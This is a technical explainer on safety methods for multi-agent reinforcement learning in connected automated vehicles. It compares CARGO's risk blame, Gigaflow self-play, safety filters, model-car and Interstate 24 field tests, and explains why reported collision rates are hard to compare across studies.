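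Penalizing the whole team would penalize A, but also every car that had nothing to do with the crash. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) instead penalizes each car for the risk it could have avoided. The method is for on-ramp merging among simulated human drivers. It runs only during training, and on the road each car follows its own policy.

The software first learns which cars influence which others. To test whether car A influences car B, it predicts B's next action from what A actually did and compares this with the average prediction over everything A could have done. If the two predictions differ clearly, it records a link from A to B. A car also earns extra reward if its influence leads others to take actions that help the team.

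The software measures the risk of each action a car could take by using a generative model to produce eight possible one-second futures and averaging the costs of the worst two. It then constructs a safer version of the car's policy by multiplying the probability of each action by e^(−risk) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose A brakes hard or eases off with equal probability, and the risks to B are 2 and 0, respectively. The safer version brakes hard 12% of the time and has an average risk of 0.24. Braking hard therefore has an excess risk of 2 − 0.24 = 1.76, and easing off has none.

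In the three-car chain, this penalizes A because A is linked to B, which is in the crash. The method could fail in a longer chain. If a fourth car, D, hits C, and A directly influences only B, then A has no link to either car in the crash and may not be penalized. One second is also short, because a car at 25 m/s needs about four seconds to stop.

The links can also be wrong. In a test with three vehicles, B sometimes copied A's action and C sometimes copied B's, while a hidden shared preference made all three behave alike. When B and C each copied in 20% of steps, the software found both real links and almost no false ones. At 10%, it still found the real links in more than 90% of cases, but it also reported a nonexistent direct link from A to C in 68% of cases.

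#### Checking all the limits together

Blame determines how much each car has to reduce its risk in the next update. These demands can conflict with each other or exceed what the trust region allows, so Teng and colleagues cap each one at half of what a single update could achieve. The software then works through a list of candidate policies:

- It tries the update that is best for reward, and accepts it if the predicted cost of every car stays below its limit with some margin.
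- Otherwise, it looks for an update that also makes the reductions that blame demands, in full or scaled down in steps to an eighth.
- If none of these passes, it drops the demands and keeps only the cost limits.
- If that fails too, it keeps the old policy.

Because every candidate contains the new policies of all cars, this check would catch the mistake at the narrow crossing. But it has its own scaling problem. Teng and colleagues define the predicted cost as a sum over all joint actions, and each added car multiplies the number of joint actions by five. They leave larger teams to future work.

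#### What it achieved at the on-ramp

Teng and colleagues tested each method in 300 episodes per traffic level. Dense traffic had four or five CAVs and as many simulated human drivers. They counted an episode as a success if every ramp vehicle merged and no vehicles collided. Safe-MAA2C is a merging method by Chen and colleagues.

| Method | Success, light | Crash, light | Success, medium | Crash, medium | Success, dense | Crash, dense |
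|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 78.7% | 10.7% | 48.3% | 13.3% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Safe-MAA2C | 83.3% | 2.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% | 10.7% |
| Predictive control | 73.7% | 16.7% | 23.0% | 34.0% | 18.7% | 45.0% |
| CARGO | 88.0% | 2.0% | 50.7% | 2.7% | 31.0% | 4.7% |

In dense traffic, Teng and colleagues report a success rate of 31%, compared with 18.7% for the best alternative (a 66% increase), and a crash rate of 4.7%, compared with 10.7% for the alternative with the fewest crashes (a 56% decrease). In 64% of episodes with their method, nobody crashed but the ramp vehicles did not all merge. In light traffic, the reported 14% reduction in crashes means that six episodes had a crash instead of seven.

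Assigning blame seems to help speed more than safety. When Teng and colleagues required equal corrections from every car in dense traffic instead of assigning blame, the crash rate rose only slightly, to 6.7%, but average speed dropped from 22.0 to 13.9 m/s and the success rate fell to 13%. With neither blame nor the cost limits, 14.3% of episodes had a crash.

When MAPPO-Lagrangian replaced CARGO's update in light traffic, crashes occurred in 22.7% of episodes. CARGO with no cost limits crashed in only 7.7% of episodes in the same traffic. The Lagrange multipliers therefore made driving more dangerous, which suggests that they were poorly tuned for this task, so the result is weak evidence against using multipliers.

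Teng and colleagues' safety result also covers only the expected cost of an update that has passed the check, and only if the prediction error stays below an allowance they chose by hand. It does not apply when the software keeps an old policy that already exceeds its limit. The simulated human drivers were also easier to predict than real ones, with only 5% random variation in their acceleration and steering.

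### The case for ordinary penalties and far more practice

Perhaps none of these methods is necessary with enough training. The policies with 0.05 collisions per kilometre trained on at most about 45,000 kilometres each, even assuming that 16 cars drove at the speed limit throughout. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) presented Gigaflow, which trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). In self-play, every vehicle follows a version of the same learning policy, so the traffic becomes more skilled as the policy does.

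Gigaflow has no filter, shield or cost limit. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that in a long test its vehicles drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting collisions and driving off the road. The best reward in Xu and colleagues' test led to a collision every 20 kilometres. The two figures come from different maps and traffic, but a difference this large suggests that the amount and variety of practice matter more than the form of the penalty. A policy like Gigaflow's also does not depend on messages or cooperative neighbours, which the strongest guarantees require.

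However, the figure comes from a simplified simulation. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps. According to *SHRED* (2026), Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists received destinations in the same way as its cars and moved by the same equations, so no pedestrian could step sideways off a kerb. The policy also received the exact positions of other road users rather than camera images.

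Most importantly, the vehicles met only drivers trained with them. In the CARLA simulator's benchmarks, the other cars follow fixed programs. Sisask and colleagues list 0.07, 0.00 and 0.08 collisions with vehicles for Gigaflow on three sets of routes there. Such rates in CARLA are normally per kilometre, which would mean a collision every 12 to 14 kilometres on two of the three sets. The other car may have been at fault in some of these collisions. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 15 collisions involving their own policy and found that another car had caused at least four.

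*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* isolates this effect by testing policies, trained by self-play for 100 billion steps, both among copies of themselves and among cars that follow a standard formula for human driving. More training did not close the gap between the two settings. To address this, Gigaflow varies the rewards so that the policy meets both careful and reckless drivers during training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* describes this approach as highly effective.

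#### What a penalty leaves out

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu, with a network a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. A driver that collided at speed v lost C · (1 + 0.1v) points, where C was a random number between 0 and 1 for each driver. Reaching the next waypoint earned 0.25 points. At 10 m/s, a driver with C = 1 therefore lost as much in a crash as it earned from eight waypoints, while a driver with C = 0.1 lost less than it earned from one. For the tests, they set C to 1.

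Their better policy collided with other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's. But on one set of CARLA routes it scored 29 out of 100, compared with Gigaflow's 93, mainly because it broke other rules. The penalty for running a red light applied when a car crossed a line across its own lane. In 16% of the 110 violations they examined, the car avoided the line by driving through the oncoming lane. The reward contained nothing about stop signs, so the policy stopped at them mostly when another vehicle was coming. In 14% of 117 stop-sign violations, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

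A filter partly shares this weakness, because it also enforces only the rules someone has written down. But a policy that maximises reward searches for gaps in those rules, and does so more thoroughly with more training.

Newer systems add some of what earlier ones left out. *SHRED* trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, each with their own way of moving and their own rewards. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that drive from camera images, and finds that performance keeps improving with more self-play. However, self-play policies can drift away from human habits and become unpredictable to people, which more self-play may not fix. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses this by adding a reward for acting as a model of human driving would.

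The figure of 3 million kilometres between incidents is an average, like the limit d. At that rate, a million cars that each drive 30 kilometres a day would have about ten incidents a day. Xu and colleagues' filter works with any policy, including one trained by self-play, and a policy with so much practice would probably trigger it rarely. But the filter's assumptions fail in front of H, so the car would have to rely on the policy alone there.

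## What simulation, scale-model and road tests show

The evidence for Gigaflow is the distance its vehicles drove, so more driving would strengthen it. Xu and colleagues' filter is instead supported by a proof that covers every state in the certified set, and more simulated driving would add nothing to that proof. But the proof applies to real cars only if they brake and steer as the equations in the proof predict, enter the road in a state from which all of them can still stop, and exchange correct messages without delay.

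A test of a filtered car therefore has to find out how often one of these conditions fails, instead of estimating how often the policy crashes, as a test of an unfiltered policy does. Xu and colleagues' simulator cannot show how often the conditions fail, because it moves the cars with the same equations the filter uses. Tests with model cars add imperfect motors and position data, and tests on public roads add human drivers.

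### Replacing the drivers at a roundabout

Xu and colleagues' last experiment uses drone recordings of human drivers at a roundabout in Aachen. They selected 112 stretches of the recordings that contain only cars and vans. In these, 1,264 vehicles drive a total of 115 km in 4.4 vehicle-hours. In the simulation, a controlled vehicle replaces each human-driven one. It appears at the recorded time, position and speed, and follows the human driver's route to the last recorded position.

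The vehicles kept their real sizes. The recordings contain no braking limits, so Xu and colleagues assumed 6 m/s² for cars and 5 m/s² for vans. They tested ten policies fine-tuned on this roundabout and left the filter on.

| | Human drivers | Filtered policies |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Stopped before entering the ring | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Average time to the merge point | 4.50 s | 2.59 s |
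| Average time from there to the end | 9.04 s | 8.80 s |
| Median jerk | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

No vehicle touched another vehicle or a lane edge, and all reached their destinations. The median travel time fell by 14%, and about 90% of the average saving came before the merge point. In one case, a human driver stopped and waited three seconds for a circulating car. The filtered vehicle entered ahead of that car at 10 m/s without slowing.

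The 14% time saving does not isolate the effect of learning, because the policies knew every other vehicle's route and could ignore right of way, while the human drivers had neither advantage. A conventional controller with the same information might save as much time. Xu and colleagues did not test one here, but Deshpande and Jankovic's merging controller, which uses no learning, also beat a first-come, first-served rule.

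The ride was also rougher. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was about four times the level in human driving because neither the reward nor the filter penalises it. Limiting jerk would probably reduce the time saved.

No human drivers remained in the simulated traffic, so the experiment doesn't show how the filter performs in mixed traffic. It did test one of the proof's conditions, because the vehicles joined at speeds and positions that real people had chosen, and at every step all of them could still stop safely. Drivers at this roundabout therefore seem to arrive in states that the filter can handle. It is not known whether the same is true of a motorway ramp, where cars arrive much faster.

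### What 115 kilometres can rule out

Suppose the replay were the only evidence for the filter. If crashes are independent and happen r times per kilometre on average, the chance of driving D kilometres without one is e^(−rD), which falls to 5% when rD is about 3. So after D kilometres without a crash, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/D per kilometre, a result known as the rule of three.

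For 115 km, the limit is 0.026 crashes per kilometre, or one every 38 km. A car that crashed once every 50 km on average would have a 10% chance of passing the test.

The 115 km is the length of the recorded traffic, and Xu and colleagues do not state how far the ten policies drove in total. If each policy drove the whole recording, the total is about 1,150 km and the limit drops to one crash every 380 km. That limit is too low, because all ten policies met the same arriving traffic in the same place.

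Kilometres may also be the wrong unit, since most of the risk at a roundabout comes from entering it. If each of the 1,264 vehicles entered once, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the crash rate of one per 421 entries. A commuter who uses the roundabout twice a day would make 421 entries in seven months.

A useful target is far stricter, such as one crash per 500,000 km. This figure is invented, and for a car that drives 30 km a day it means one crash in about 45 years. Cars would have to drive 1.5 million km without a crash to show that they meet it. At the roundabout's average speed of 26 km/h, one car would need six and a half years of driving day and night. If it crashed once during the test, the required distance would rise to about 2.4 million km.

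When many learning vehicles share the road, test results also go out of date. How often a car crashes depends on the policies of the cars around it, so test mileage applies only to the mix of software on the road at the time. If five makers each released a new policy four times a year, at different times, the mix would change about every 18 days. A test fleet would need about 130 cars, driving day and night, to cover 1.5 million km before the next change.

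A proof makes testing easier because its conditions are much simpler to observe than crashes. A real car could check ten times a second whether it ended up where the equations predicted, which would give about 158,000 checks in 4.4 hours. If none failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 50,000, although consecutive checks are not fully independent. Engineers would also have to seek out rare situations such as icy roads. Xu and colleagues have not yet tested their filter on physical vehicles but plan to do so in their laboratory.

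### From simulation to model cars

Learned policies have driven physical vehicles without such a filter. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2023) listed the drop in performance from simulation to reality as one of the field's challenges. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this drop.

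Their laboratory has 20 model cars at 1:18 scale, each 22 cm long. The track combines an eight-lane intersection, a motorway loop and several ramps. Beerwerth and colleagues trained three policies with MAPPO, using four simulated cars on the intersection alone. They then ran the policies on the whole track without further training, which is what "zero-shot" means, in three environments:

- The training simulation carries out every command instantly and without error.
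- The digital twin is a more detailed simulation. It uses a vehicle model fitted to data from the real model cars and includes sensor and actuation errors.
- The physical laboratory has real motors with delays, and a ceiling camera that measures the cars' positions imperfectly.

In each environment, three cars drove 27 runs of 18 seconds. The table gives averages over the runs.

| | Simulation | Digital twin | Model cars |
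|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions between cars per 100 m | 0.37 | 2.10 | 4.49 |
| Standard deviation | 1.33 | 2.80 | 6.26 |
| Metres outside the lane per 100 m | 46.0 | 38.8 | 41.1 |
| Average speed | 0.76 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 0.73 m/s |

The three cars together covered about 40 metres per run and 1.1 km in each environment, so these rates correspond to roughly 4, 24 and 48 collisions. Collisions increased almost sixfold from the first simulation to the second, then roughly doubled on the model cars.

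Part of the sixfold increase may come from a change in how the cars carry out the policy's actions. The training simulation applies the actions directly, while in the twin and the laboratory, software first turns them into a planned path that a separate controller follows. This controller smooths the steering, and the cars kept to their lanes slightly better with it. The vehicle model and the errors changed at the same time, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

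The twin and the laboratory use the same controller, so Beerwerth and colleagues attribute the doubling between them to sensor noise and to delays in actuation and communication. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The difference is only 1.8 standard errors even if all 27 runs are treated as independent, although they share three policies and three sets of starting positions. Beerwerth and colleagues also report interquartile means of 0.47, 1.47 and 2.45, which average the middle half of the runs and are less sensitive to a few bad ones. The 0.47 is hard to reconcile with an overall mean of 0.37, since a single collision in a run amounts to about 2.4 per 100 metres.

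The number of cars may be the most important detail for the problem of many vehicles acting at once. Beerwerth and colleagues limited the benchmark to three cars because, when they tried five, collisions became so frequent that people had to keep intervening.

Tests with model cars make braking look easier than it is for full-size cars. At 0.73 m/s and a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², a model car stops within about 5 cm, a quarter of its length. A full-size car at 13.9 m/s needs 16 metres, or three and a half car lengths. A one-step filter would therefore hardly ever run out of safe actions on this track.

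Xu and colleagues' clearance of 10 cm between vehicles shrinks to less than 6 mm at 1:18 scale. Noise in the camera data can make two model cars appear to overlap when they do not, so a filter for them would probably need a larger clearance than that.

The laboratory also supplied every car's state to the planner, which ran on an external computer, so the cars did not have to detect each other. Smith and colleagues' tenth-scale cars were closer to real CAVs in that respect, because they carried their own sensors and exchanged messages by Wi-Fi.

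### Learned controllers on a public motorway

In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium ran 100 cars with experimental controllers in the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville to try to smooth out stop-and-go waves and save fuel. The cars were specially equipped Nissan Rogues, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the cars had level 2 automation, in which a person supervises the car at all times, and that the team trained more than 150 drivers.

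*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes a motorway test that seems to be the obvious precedent for learning-based connected and automated vehicles in real traffic. The cars did not learn together, because their controller was trained with a single-agent algorithm. During training, one automated car and a line of simulated human drivers followed a speed profile recorded on the same motorway. On the road, the cars exchanged no messages with each other. A central server sent them target speeds based on traffic data about three minutes old.

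The controller influenced only the car's speed, through adaptive cruise control, a common feature that holds a chosen speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead. The human driver steered.

Jang and colleagues describe a safety rule in detail for another version of the controller, which the team did not deploy. This version commands acceleration directly, and the rule makes the car brake at 3 m/s² when a modified time to collision falls below 6 seconds. The modification inflates the car's own speed v to

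v · (1 + 4/30) + 1

If both cars drive at 30 m/s, the inflated closing speed is 5 m/s, so the rule takes effect when the gap falls below 30 metres. Without this inflation, two cars at equal speed would have an infinite time to collision, however close they were.

The rule starts braking 210 metres from a stationary car, and the following car needs 150 metres to stop. The rule does not leave enough room behind a car that brakes hard. A leader that brakes from 30 m/s at 6 m/s² stops after 75 metres, so a follower 30 metres behind has 105 metres available but needs 150. The rule served mainly to improve training, and Jang and colleagues note that the cars had many other failsafes on the road.

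The test shows that learned controllers can work on 100 cars in public traffic with people supervising them. It provides little evidence about how cars with learned controllers interact with each other. The team chose its controllers in simulations in which 4% of the vehicles were automated. At that share, if the automated cars are spread randomly through traffic, only one in 25 has another automated car directly ahead.

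#### Sixty-seven learning speed signs

Jointly trained policies have also been used on Interstate 24, but they control speed limits. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes 67 electronic signs along 17 miles of the motorway. Each sign is an agent that picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour every 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues used MAPPO to train eight signs together in a simulator. After further simulations and a trial in which the system received live data but did not control the signs, it took control in March 2024. It had made about 10 million decisions by the end of April.

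Under the signs' joint safety rule, the speed limit may drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. This rule is easy to divide among the signs because they stand in a line. The sign furthest down the road decides first, and each sign before it chooses from limits up to 10 mph above the next one. Brorholt and colleagues' platoon shields and Hegde and Bouroche's dependency graph rely on the same kind of order, which the cars on a full roundabout lack.

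Further guards correct the result. One removes isolated peaks, for example by changing 30, 60, 50 to 30, 30, 50. Zhang and colleagues report that up to 98% of the final decisions came from the policy without help from the guards.

That percentage measures how often the policy obeyed the operator's rules, not how many crashes it prevented. Controlling a sign is also more forgiving than controlling a car. The policy has 30 seconds for each decision instead of a tenth of a second, and drivers still keep their own distance if the limit is badly chosen.

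### Why collision rates cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line up the results of all these tests and pick the method with the fewest collisions. But researchers count different things:

| Work | Unit | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | collisions per km | any contact with a vehicle or lane edge; contact between two vehicles counts twice |
| Beerwerth and colleagues | collisions per 100 m of model track | two cars that overlap for at least 0.3 s |
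| Deshpande and Jankovic | share of runs | overlapping safety circles |
| Teng and colleagues | share of episodes | a collision between vehicles |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (Gigaflow) | km between incidents | collisions and driving off the road |

Converting the collision rates to the same units does not make them comparable. Beerwerth and colleagues' 4.49 collisions per 100 metres are 45 per kilometre, 32 times the 1.39 per kilometre of Xu and colleagues' unfiltered policies. But 100 metres at 1:18 scale represent 1.8 km of road, so the scaled rate is 2.5 per kilometre. Counting each crash twice, as Xu and colleagues do, would raise it to 5. Including contact with lane edges, which Beerwerth and colleagues record separately, would raise it further.

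The 0.3-second threshold prevents false alarms from noisy position data, but it further lowers the recorded collision rate. A model car travels its own length in that time, so a brief scrape may not count.

The share of episodes with a crash depends on how long each episode lasts. If cars crash in 5% of 20-second episodes, the same driving leads to a crash in about 14% of one-minute episodes. Results also depend on where a crashed car restarts. Xu and colleagues' simulator moves it to a new route, while people in the laboratory put it back near where it crashed, where the same conflict may still exist.

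The simulators also differ in the dangers they present. CARLA simulates vehicle physics and camera images, but SigmaRL, which Xu and colleagues used, moves the cars by simple equations. Other platforms specialise in radio links. Sharma and colleagues compare seven platforms for connected driving, including Plexe, which simulates platoons, and OpenCDA, which offers ready-made software for cooperative driving. Only their own platform, CADET, models computers of different speeds.

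Many simulators pause the traffic while the software calculates, so their results do not include the effect of computing delay. In CADET, the traffic can keep moving during the calculation. The delay matters for a filter with small clearances. Xu and colleagues' filter took about 14 milliseconds per step in the roundabout test. If a car at 13.9 m/s starts to brake 14 milliseconds late, it stops 19 cm further on, almost twice the filter's clearance.

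Comparisons are meaningful within a study that holds everything else constant, as Xu and colleagues did for their eleven filters. To compare methods across studies, researchers would need to run each other's methods on a common benchmark. Beerwerth and colleagues' open platform makes this possible for policies. A filter could run on it too, although three slow cars would not be a demanding test.

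### When safety depends on another maker's software

Anyone who wants to put such a car on the road needs a safety case, which is a written argument that the car is safe, with evidence for each step. For a car with Xu and colleagues' filter, the argument would centre on the proof, and the maker would need evidence that each of the proof's conditions holds.

The proof depends on the brakes and steering of every maker's cars, but a maker can test only its own. Each car calculates how its neighbours would carry out an emergency stop. In Xu and colleagues' tests, all cars brake while steering towards a point on the route, about 12 metres ahead at a speed of 13.9 m/s. If another maker's cars steer differently during the stop, the calculated paths are wrong.

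The makers also have to agree on settings. The proof requires two cars' shares of the allowance, the distance they may lose, to add up to 100%. Suppose C follows 20 metres behind A, and C's maker uses Xu and colleagues' formula, which gives C 84%, while A's maker prefers an equal split, which gives A 50%. Together, the cars may use 134% of the allowance, although each follows its own rules. The two makers must also choose the same decay rate λ, because it determines the size of the allowance.

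Wrong data about a vehicle have a similar effect. A van that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 19.3 metres to stop from 13.9 m/s. If its maker reports 6 m/s², other vehicles calculate a stopping distance of 16.1 metres. A car that merges in front of the van could then leave it 3.2 metres too little room to stop.

Neither project on Interstate 24 had to deal with this, since the cars exchanged no messages with each other and one system controlled all the signs. A mixed fleet would need a common specification for the emergency stop, the shares and λ, and tests that every maker's software has to pass. Each message could include the sender's version of the specification. A car that did not recognize the version would have to treat the sender like a human driver and keep a larger gap. Many cars would lose the benefit of the small gaps while makers updated their fleets at different times.

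Hegde and Bouroche's worst-case shield requires less agreement between cars, because it needs only limits on how hard neighbouring cars can brake or accelerate, but it leaves larger gaps between them.

Xu and colleagues' filter would make it easier to establish who was at fault in a crash. Each car's limits depend only on the agreed settings and on the states and routes that both cars broadcast, so an investigator with the recorded messages could recalculate the limits and check which car had exceeded its share.
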